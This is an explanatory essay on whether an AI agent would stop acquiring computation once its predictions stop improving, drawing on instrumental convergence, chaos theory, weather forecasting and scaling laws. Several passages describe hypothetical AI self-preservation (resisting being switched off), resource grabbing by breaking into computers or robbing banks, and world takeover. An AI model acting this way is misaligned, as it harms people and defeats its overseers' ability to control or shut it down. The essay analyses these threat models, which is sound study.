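# Would an intelligent agent stop acquiring computation once its predictions stop improving, and what would it do next?

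## The question and the argument for stopping

Many writers on artificial intelligence expect a sufficiently capable AI system to keep acquiring computing power, energy and raw materials, more or less regardless of its purpose. A contrary view starts from the fact that each gain in forecasting accuracy tends to require more resources than the last. If a system wants computing power in order to predict things, another machine should eventually improve its predictions too little to be worth acquiring, and a very intelligent system ought to recognize this and stop. It might then sit idle, look for new things to learn, or simply watch.

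Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of forecasting the national wheat harvest and gives it a budget that it may spend on another data centre. The system is an *agent*, meaning that it chooses actions based on the results it expects from them. Its *final goal*, the one it pursues for its own sake, is an accurate forecast. The data centre is an *instrumental goal*, which the agent pursues only because it helps with the forecast. *Prediction* means using what the agent has observed (rainfall, satellite images, past yields) to assign probabilities to what it has not observed, in this case the tonnes of wheat that farmers will harvest. *Computation*, or compute, means both the processing an agent can perform and the chips, energy and time needed for it.

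The agent cannot be sure how much a data centre would help, so it compares its options by *expected utility*, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each percentage point of forecasting error removed is worth one unit. The data centre has a 70% chance of cutting the error from 6% to 5% and a 30% chance of changing nothing, so its expected utility is 0.7 units. The same money would buy soil sensors that are certain to remove half a point, worth 0.5 units, so the agent builds the data centre. A second data centre has a 70% chance of removing only another half point, which is worth 0.35 units. The sensors are still worth 0.5, so the agent buys them instead. The numbers are invented, but they show that an agent can stop adding computation without losing interest in it or becoming less ambitious. The agent used the same rule both times, and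 its choice changed because the *marginal value* of a data centre (what one more adds to the achievement of the agent's goals) had fallen.

### Why agents with different goals would want the same things

The expectation that an agent would keep acquiring resources comes mainly from two papers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and gather resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, Omohundro named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and argued that having more of them helps a system do better at almost any goal.

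Omohundro's running example is a robot that wants only to win at chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) argues that the robot needs computation to run its search algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. This gives it a motive to break into computers and rob banks, and its goal gives no weight to the harm because it counts only chess wins.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the *instrumental convergence thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom sorted these goals into five categories: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, perfecting technology, and acquiring resources. An agent could pursue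 them without anything like an urge, which Bostrom compares to the way most people predictably file tax returns without having a drive to do so.

For resources, the reason lies in their generality. Good enough technology can turn matter and energy into nearly anything, so an agent can use them whatever it happens to want. There is a small theorem behind this, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of plans open to an agent now and $\Pi_2$ a larger set that contains all of them. If the old plans keep their value and cost no more than before, and $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of a plan $\pi$, then

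$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi).$$

Extra options cannot lower the best result an agent can expect if acquiring them takes no time and has no side effects. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and provokes other people, and these effects can leave the agent worse off even though it has more resources.

The convergence thesis does not specify how much an agent would acquire, as its critics have pointed out. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are often made together: that something would be useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad would find money useful for many goals and hopes to receive a salary every month, but would not necessarily rob a bank given a safe chance, because other values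 weigh against it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis. It calls a goal convergent if an agent whose final goals were drawn at random would more likely than not pursue it, and power arguably meets this definition. But without knowing an agent's final goals, we often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power, and the thesis then predicts little.

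### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for stopping tries to supply the missing quantity, or at least to show that it is finite.

1. An agent wants computation for the predictions it gives.
2. Predictive returns diminish: each further unit of computation improves the agent's predictions by less than the unit before.
3. Acquiring computation has a cost.
4. A rational agent stops acquiring a thing when the cost of one more unit exceeds the gain.

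Therefore the agent will at some point stop acquiring computation.

Two of these premises are claims about the world that evidence can support or weaken. Whether predictive returns diminish depends on mathematics, physics and the systems an agent tries to forecast. Whether computation takes significant resources away from other uses depends on engineering and on what else the agent could do with those resources.

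The least controversial part of the argument is the claim about rationality, that an agent stops buying computation when another unit costs more than it is worth. Stating this rule exactly takes some care, because the agent must also judge what a unit bought today makes possible later. Omohundro, who did the most to spread the idea that machines would seek more resources, relies on a similar rule called the resource balance principle. It says that a rational system moves resources among its parts until the last unit adds the same expected utility in each. The wheat forecaster follows this principle when it shifts its spending from data centres to sensors.

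The remaining claim is that an agent wants computation for the predictions it gives. This is a claim about the agent's goals, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. One of his examples is an agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi indefinitely. Such an agent would still want computation for that purpose after its predictions about the world stopped improving. Other goals could lead an agent to stop sooner. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. That AI would limit its computation even if each addition improved its predictions as much as the last.

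The argument also has a logical gap. Even if the gains from more computation diminish and its cost stays above zero, the gains may never fall below the cost, because the cost may fall too. In the wheat example, they did fall below it because the sensors held their value while the data centres lost theirs. In 2012 Bostrom considered a similar idea, that a superintelligence without rivals might want only enough computation to run its mind and some virtual reality. He rejected it, partly because he expected the cost of further resources to keep falling.

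### Who has argued for diminishing returns

Writers on the limits of intelligence have mostly used the premises about prediction to argue against the idea of machines with almost unlimited powers. The clearest statement is *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, by the computer scientist Curry Guinn (2020). Guinn proposes that the main function of cognition is to predict the future and plan accordingly, then argues that an exponential increase in knowledge may extend an agent's foresight only linearly. One obstacle is chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin a forecast. Another is that the number of possible futures a planner must search grows explosively. Guinn concludes that a superintelligent machine might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. But Guinn also assumes that computing power will keep growing exponentially, and does not ask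 whether the machines themselves would stop seeking more of it. The inference that an agent would stop acquiring computation because more of it helps little is therefore not in the paper.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson similarly argue that a system that can be proven chaotic offers diminishing returns to intelligence, even for a mind with unlimited memory and processing. Such a mind could still learn a lot, including the statistics of chaotic motion where those are stable. One reader objected that intelligence is for acting as well as for predicting. An expert pinball player does not calculate the ball's path far ahead, but keeps the ball where the player can still control it. Similarly, a farmer with an irrigation system has less need to predict rain. The objection is compatible with the point about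 chaos, but it challenges the assumption that computation is useful only for making predictions.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a blog post on the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that self-improving machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". According to the post, it is plausible that machine design resembles chess, where a lot of extra searching adds only a little skill. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then intelligence at time $T$ grows like $T \log T$, barely faster than a straight line. That may be enough to rule out an explosion, but $T \log T$ has no ceiling, so a machine on that curve keeps improving as long as it keeps devoting computation to design. Diminishing returns alone would not give it a reason to stop, unless the drawbacks of using more computation outweighed the remaining gains.

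On internet forums, the dispute has mostly been about where returns flatten, rather than whether they do. *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be "Easy"?* takes it as obvious that returns diminish somewhere and asks why anyone is confident that the point lies far beyond the smartest humans. It argues that human dominance rests on intelligence, so evolution should have increased intelligence until more of it was no longer a net benefit. One reply is that evolution was also constrained by the width of the birth canal, the supply of calories and the needs of other organs, none of which limit silicon. This seems right. The human brain marks the point where more intelligence stopped being a net benefit for an ape, and a machine with cheaper power and no skull to limit its size could sensibly go further, though the reply doesn't establish how much further. At the extreme, a forum post called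 *Prediction* forecasts that an uncontrollable AI would very likely convert the whole surface of the Earth into itself.

### Idling, exploring and observing

Grant for the moment that the wheat forecaster has bought its last data centre. It might start *idling*, which means doing little or nothing: it issues a forecast every summer with the machines it has and otherwise leaves them switched off. It might take to *exploring*, seeking new data by acting, for instance by sowing test plots or paying farmers to try unfamiliar seed. Or it might settle into *observing*, gathering data while leaving the world undisturbed, in which case it reads satellite images and weather stations and touches no field. (Omohundro's writings also contain an "exploration drive", but that is a search for further resources, and so a part of acquisition.)

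The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses it to illustrate an agent that idles once thinking is no longer worth the resources it takes.

The argument for stopping doesn't show which of these courses the agent would take, because it only covers whether one more unit of computation is worth the resources it takes. What happens next depends on the agent's final goal and on what else would serve it. If sensors are cheap and informative, a forecaster that cares about accuracy will observe. If nobody has ever grown a certain seed, the forecaster can't learn its yield by observation alone, so it has a reason to plant some. If neither sensors nor test plots are worth their cost, it idles. The stop may not last, since a run of surprising data can give the agent something new to compute and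 make another data centre worth buying.

These three courses may appeal partly because people associate scientific curiosity, contemplation and indifference to possessions with wisdom, so it feels natural that a supremely intelligent being would develop them. Bostrom lists all three traits among the values that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence will share. Designers might build an agent that has them, but intelligence alone would not produce them.

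### Stopping is different from being harmless

Thorstad faults the case for catastrophic power-seeking for leaving out how much power an agent would pursue, and the argument for stopping has the same gap. It implies that an agent would acquire a finite amount of computation, but that amount could be one data centre or enough to use most of a continent's electricity.

An agent whose intelligence grows slowly can still become powerful. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that each tenfold increase in the effective computation used for training adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At that rate, an intelligence explosion is very hard to produce. The post still expects that an AI with an IQ of 250 could probably take over the world if its makers got its goals wrong, because the gap between opponents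 decides a contest. An IQ of 250 is hard to interpret, since it is far outside the range where anyone can check the scale against people, but the argument doesn't depend on that number. Guinn makes the same point with smaller advantages. A chess player that finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of its games, and employers will prefer an accounting program that finds 3% more in tax savings. Guinn still thinks such machines are unlikely to outmaneuver humanity easily, partly because people could use other machines as tools to match them.

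An agent that stops acquiring computation still has other motives that need watching. Stopping removes one of Bostrom's five categories and perhaps weakens the ones concerned with better thinking and better technology, but the agent would still want to preserve itself and keep its final goals unchanged. A wheat forecaster that wants no more data centres can't produce forecasts if someone switches it off, so it has the same motive to prevent this as Omohundro's chess robot. And until it has enough computation, it also has all of the robot's reasons for breaking into computers.

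## Why better predictions cost more and more

How much computation the wheat forecaster would buy before stopping depends on why its forecasts are wrong. If its crop model is crude, another data centre may help. If nobody has measured the soil in half the fields, the forecaster needs instruments, and extra processing is a poor substitute. Part of what decides the harvest, such as a hailstorm in July, may be impossible to foresee in April with any equipment, and the sensible response is to accept that error. In all three cases, further spending improves the forecasts less and less.

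### Averaging out the noise

Suppose the forecaster estimates the average yield by weighing the crop from $n$ random fields. A single field typically differs from the average by an amount $\sigma$, the standard deviation. Some fields come out too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. If the fields are independent of one another, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of their total is $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the total by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$. The typical error of the estimate is therefore

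$$\sqrt{\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 tonnes per hectare, sampling 100 fields gives a typical error of 0.2 tonnes per hectare. Sampling another 100 reduces it only to 0.14. Reducing the error tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, takes a hundred times as many fields, or 10,000.

The same rule applies to simulations. If the forecaster runs its crop model 100 times with randomly varied weather and averages the results, it needs 10,000 runs to gain one decimal place. A data centre can do those runs, whereas sampling real fields requires somebody to cut and weigh the wheat. In both cases, good design reduces the number of samples needed. Sampling each soil type separately, for example, removes the differences between soils from $\sigma$, though the error still shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. Averaging does not reduce an error that all the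 samples share. If the scale reads 3% heavy, the average will be 3% too high even with 10,000 fields, and fixing that requires a better scale.

### What a fixed body of evidence supports

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that an AI system is unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting itself, because rewriting doesn't supply new data. The argument starts from a model of Bostrom's, in which a system's intelligence $I$ grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall lets recalcitrance rise as well:

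$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}.$$

The numerator is effort, the denominator is recalcitrance, and all four constants are positive. As $I$ becomes large, the growth rate approaches $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$, so intelligence grows linearly instead of exploding.

To find out whether recalcitrance really does rise, Benthall looks at prediction, on the view that becoming more intelligent in some domain partly consists in predicting it better. The model agent predicts by Bayes' theorem:

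$$P(H\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}.$$

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a fungus is spreading through the wheat, and $D$ the yellow patches on this week's satellite images. The agent starts with a prior, $P(H)$, the probability it gave $H$ before seeing the images. To update it, the agent multiplies the prior by the probability of the patches if the fungus were spreading, then divides by their overall probability.

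An agent could predict better in four ways. It could calculate the formula more accurately, until the calculation is exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from a better prior, although Benthall holds that no agent can improve its prior intelligently, since the prior is by definition whatever the agent believes before it learns from data. Finally, it could get better data. Benthall sets no upper bound on how good the data can be, but the agent has to interact with the world to get it. Better predictions would therefore mostly require faster hardware and more informative data.

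Benthall offers this conclusion as a reason to worry less about an intelligence explosion, but it is in tension with the argument for stopping. An agent that can't improve much by rewriting itself has a stronger motive to acquire machines and instruments.

Readers made two main objections to *Don't Fear the Reaper* in a forum discussion. The first was that Benthall had shown that a limit on self-improvement exists but not where it lies. Self-improvement that levels off far above human intelligence would still produce a superintelligence. Benthall concedes that the argument is not decisive. The second was that the Bayesian model leaves out most of what makes a reasoner good. If reasoning were only Bayes' theorem, people would differ only in their speed and their data, but much of the skill lies in finding good approximations when data and memory are limited, and in learning from experience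 which hypotheses deserve a high prior. The same reader added that an AI system with internet access would have far more data than it could process in a reasonable time, so computation could remain its bottleneck for a long while.

An agent should distrust a claim that its data are exhausted if the claim rests on one way of using them. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of data. That estimate assumed the forecaster would search the archive for a day like today and predict whatever followed it. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of records now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, partly because they can apply what happened in one region to similar conditions in another. But no method can extract information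 that the record lacks, and these networks have trouble forecasting extremes unlike any in their training data.

### Problems that grow faster than computers

Sometimes an agent has all the data it needs, but the calculation is still too long. Suppose an inspector wants the shortest round trip through a set of fields. Ten fields allow 181,440 different trips, and twenty allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$. A computer that checks a billion trips per second would need almost two years to check every trip for twenty fields, and almost forty years for twenty-one. Faster methods exist, but this problem belongs to a large family whose hardest cases, computer scientists believe, probably have no fast exact solution. Exact Bayesian updating over many linked variables belongs to the same family. If the work doubles with each extra element, an agent with a thousand times more computation can handle only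 about ten more elements, since $2^{10}$ is roughly a thousand.

The writer Ramez Naam applied this reasoning to intelligence. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Naam expected designing more intelligent minds to be hard in the same way, which would make runaway improvement very unlikely.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the blogger Gwern, breaks this argument into premises and disputes most of them. Many of the discouraging results concern exact answers in the worst case, which agents rarely need. By 2007, for instance, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of error can take an enormous amount of computation, but a forecaster who needs to predict the harvest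 only to the nearest 1% doesn't need that precision.

Gwern also points out that complexity theory describes how the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, and by design leaves out constant factors such as hardware speed. Two agents can therefore be on the same curve while one is a thousand times faster. If the computation needed grows with the square of the problem's size, the faster agent can handle problems about 32 times as large, but if it doubles with each added element, the faster agent can handle only about ten more elements. For the hardest problems, then, the reply about approximation seems stronger than this one.

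Small leads also add up, as they do for Guinn's chess player. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of games. Princeton CITP bases its comparison with chess on these ratings, which rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. Gwern uses the same scale but emphasizes how far ahead of humans the programs ended up. In 2016 the top program had a rating of about 3358, against a peak of about 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. The gap implies that the program would win about 94% of games between them, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. The two accounts are compatible, because equal gains in rating took larger and larger increases in computing power, and together those gains put the programs out of human reach.

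The most important objection to the argument about stopping is that computation need not stay fixed. Naam's projections hold it fixed, so each step up in intelligence is smaller than the one before. Gwern uses the same curve to show how much computation each further doubling would take. An agent that can acquire more computation can keep improving, and if the next step is worth having, needing much more computation for it leads the agent to acquire more. Something similar has happened in biology. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and although each added neuron presumably contributed less than the one before, the difference was enough for humans to take over the planet.

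### Chaos and the predictability horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's initial error is $\delta_0$, the error after a time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(T) = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon, which is how far ahead the forecaster can see before errors swamp the forecast:

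$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

For example, suppose errors double every two days, so that $\lambda$ is $(\ln 2)/2$, or about 0.35 per day. The forecaster knows today's temperatures to within 0.5°C and has no use for a forecast that is off by 8°C. The error reaches 8°C after four doublings, so the horizon is eight days. Halving the initial error to 0.25°C allows one more doubling, which extends the horizon by two days. Cutting the initial error a thousandfold instead allows about ten more doublings, which extends the horizon by about twenty days.

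If the forecaster halves its error by averaging over more thermometers, the square-root rule also applies, so each extra two days requires four times as many thermometers, and the full twenty days requires about a million times as many. The formula leaves out computation because it assumes a perfect model. In practice, computation can improve an imperfect model and help a forecaster work out the present state from patchy observations. But once the model is good enough, only new measurements extend the forecast horizon.

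Better measurements eventually stop helping too. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce off a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. By the formula above, making the launch a million times more precise adds fewer than nine bounces. AI Impacts adds that no instrument can remove all of the error, because quantum mechanics guarantees a little uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos then magnifies. It suspects that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, since individual neurons and small networks of them can be chaotic, but it leaves open whether the brain as a whole magnifies uncertainty from the scale of atoms. If it does, people would be harder for an AI system to manipulate, and our forecaster could not fully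 predict which farmers will plant wheat.

In ordinary chaos, a sufficiently accurate measurement can extend the prediction horizon as far as anyone likes. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids have a finite horizon, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". This is because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, and then spread to larger scales.

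Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates the idea with a weather model that forecasts seven days ahead. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes removes some of this error, but the error that remains is in smaller eddies, where it doubles twice as fast. The gain is therefore half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and so on:

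$$7\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots\right) = 14 \text{ days}.$$

Halving the width of the boxes and shortening the time step to match takes roughly eight times the computation. The first eightfold increase extends the forecast by three and a half days, and the second by less than two. After three halvings, with about 500 times the original computation, the model forecasts 13.1 days ahead, and no further increase would take it past 14.

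The forum post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, since they would also show that humans can't plan. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities there are, and nobody has. An agent can also sometimes remove chaos instead of only steering around it, as the expert pinball player does. For example, rapid vibration will hold a double pendulum upright.

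### Testing the limit on the weather

A weather forecast can fail because the model is wrong, because the starting state is wrong, or because errors too small to measure have grown. Computation and better training can improve the model, and better measurements can improve the starting state, but nothing can eliminate the smallest errors. The proposed two-week limit on weather forecasts is based on the growth of those errors.

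The early evidence for the figure was weak. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report in which errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere. Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, and Lorenz (1975) warned that the theory does not establish how fast predictability decays. Later simulations put the limit slightly higher, at around 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

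Vonich and Hakim tested the limit on past weather using GraphCast, a machine-learning model that predicts global weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. They ran a forecast from a starting state in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and compared it with what actually happened. Then they calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it, and ran the forecast again, repeating the process many times. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data.

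The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure with more precise arithmetic and tuned the starting state to fit the following 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days, and detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the errors meteorologists usually make in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

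Nobody can forecast this way, because finding the right starting state requires knowing the next month's weather. But the experiment shows that GraphCast can track the real atmosphere for about a month from some starting states. If the adjustments had corrected errors in the starting state, better measurements might someday extend forecasts well past two weeks. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design. The adjusted states reduced Pangu-Weather's error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of that gap comes from differences in the inputs the two models accept, but the gap still suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

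Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthened this suspicion. For 36 starting dates from 2017, they adjusted the GraphCast model and left the starting state alone. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%. Adjusting only the starting state reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both by 80%. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the improvement alone whether to buy better instruments or build a better model. Next, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved the forecast of another model, Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. The smaller gains that the two models share are better evidence of real errors in the starting state, though both models could also have the same flaw. When Vonich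 and Hakim allowed a separate correction to the model for every day of the forecast, the error fell by 87%, but so much freedom makes it more likely that the corrections merely fit one stretch of weather. They now doubt their earlier reading of the 30-day forecasts as evidence that the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead.

More detail, and the computation to process it, can also make a forecast worse. In physics-based models, the smallest errors grow the fastest, as Lorenz predicted, but in machine-learning weather models they don't. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They trained networks on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained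 on only the slow variables at wider intervals. Similarly, the version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that advances one hour at a time. Networks trained on coarse data seem to learn the average effect of small motions without the errors that come with them.

Since GraphCast lacks the mechanism behind Lorenz's limit, its success can't straightforwardly refute Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim (2025) answered that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, where the small motions are present, so those motions may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. This is compatible with Durran and Gingrich's (2014) suggestion that large-scale errors often limit regional forecasts. Vonich and Hakim's answer is good only if their adjusted starting states are close to the truth, rather than elaborate fits to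 weather that had already happened. The dispute now depends on which is the case, and checking the adjusted states against independent observations and further models would help to settle it.

Forecasters can predict the weather more than two weeks ahead if they predict less detail. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) argues that machine-learning forecasts deteriorate after about two weeks largely because training rewards the models for fine detail that nobody can predict at that range. The paper's model forecasts only the slowly varying parts of the weather. It performs about as well as the leading European physics-based system, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A wheat forecaster that can't tell whether it will rain on a particular day in July may still be able to predict whether July will be wetter than usual, which is closer to what it needs to know about the harvest.

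## What AI models show about returns to computation

The effect of extra computation is easier to isolate in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than in weather forecasting. Developers have given language models the same predictive task for years, using far more computation for each new model. Weather forecasters change what they try to predict as well as how they predict it.

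### Scoring a predictor of text

A developer cuts a large collection of writing and computer code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text the model has not seen, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

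$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

This average is the model's loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero.

No model can reduce its prediction error to zero on ordinary text, because the earlier words don't always determine the next one. After "My grandmother's name was", for example, hundreds of names are possible, and the earlier text may give no clue which is right. The error that remains however much computation and data the developer uses is called the irreducible loss.

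### What each tenfold increase buys

Researchers summarized the returns to computation in a formula called a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to experiments. The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They related loss to the number of adjustable values in a model, $N$, and the number of tokens it trains on, $D$:

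$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The irreducible loss is 1.69. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. Choosing the best split for every budget turns the fit into a scaling law in computation alone, with $b$ about 0.154:

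| Training operations | Loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 2.329 | – |
| $10^{22}$ | 2.139 | 0.190 |
| $10^{23}$ | 2.005 | 0.134 |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.911 | 0.094 |
| $10^{25}$ | 1.845 | 0.066 |

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss, so each gain is about 30% smaller than the one before. The last step in the table adds a thousand times as many operations as the first but reduces the loss by only about a third as much. This strongly supports the premise that predictive returns diminish for a fixed method.

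The floor of 1.69 is much less certain than the general shape. It is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model that reached it. When Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same data in *Chinchilla Scaling*, they got 1.82. The difference is as large as the gain from increasing computation from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ operations. An agent that used such a fit to estimate how much improvement was left could be badly wrong, even if the fit was based on hundreds of experiments.

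The floor also depends on what information the model has. Someone with the family's birth certificates could predict the grandmother's name, so that part of the loss is irreducible only for a predictor restricted to the text. If the supply of text ran out at 10 trillion tokens, the Hoffmann formula implies that the loss would never fall below about 1.78, however large the model became. The extra 0.09 would come from the shortage of data, so more text could remove it, but using more computation to train a bigger model could not.

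### The record since 2022

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. In pretraining, a model learns only to predict. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

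According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. These losses can't be compared with Hoffmann's floor of 1.69, because OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, which is more predictable than general writing.

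Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes about one at the later rate. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect a slowdown.

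Pretraining loss for OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then dropped sharply starting with GPT-5.3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). At the end of 2025, before the drop, an observer could easily have concluded that the models were close to the limit of prediction.

The drop is less surprising if, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and use a backlog of idle computing power. gw offers this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. If gw is right, the steep stretch is partly due to OpenAI catching up and may not last. The flat stretch would also not be evidence about the limits of prediction, because OpenAI had not managed to put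 more computation into the task.

The record has other weaknesses. The biggest for our purposes is that it shows how much loss fell per year, not per unit of computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it cuts text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen code to test on. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve. That seems reasonable, because the models' mathematical results improved over the same period, but the factor of seven is less certain than the direction of the trend.

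### Limits of a method and limits of the world

A scaling law describes how one method's prediction error falls as computation increases. Each method has its own curve, and a better method has a lower one. If an agent's returns have flattened, the cause may be noise or chaos in the world, which no method will fix, or it may be the limits of the agent's current method. The agent can't tell which from its curve, because both causes flatten it in the same way.

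*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training.

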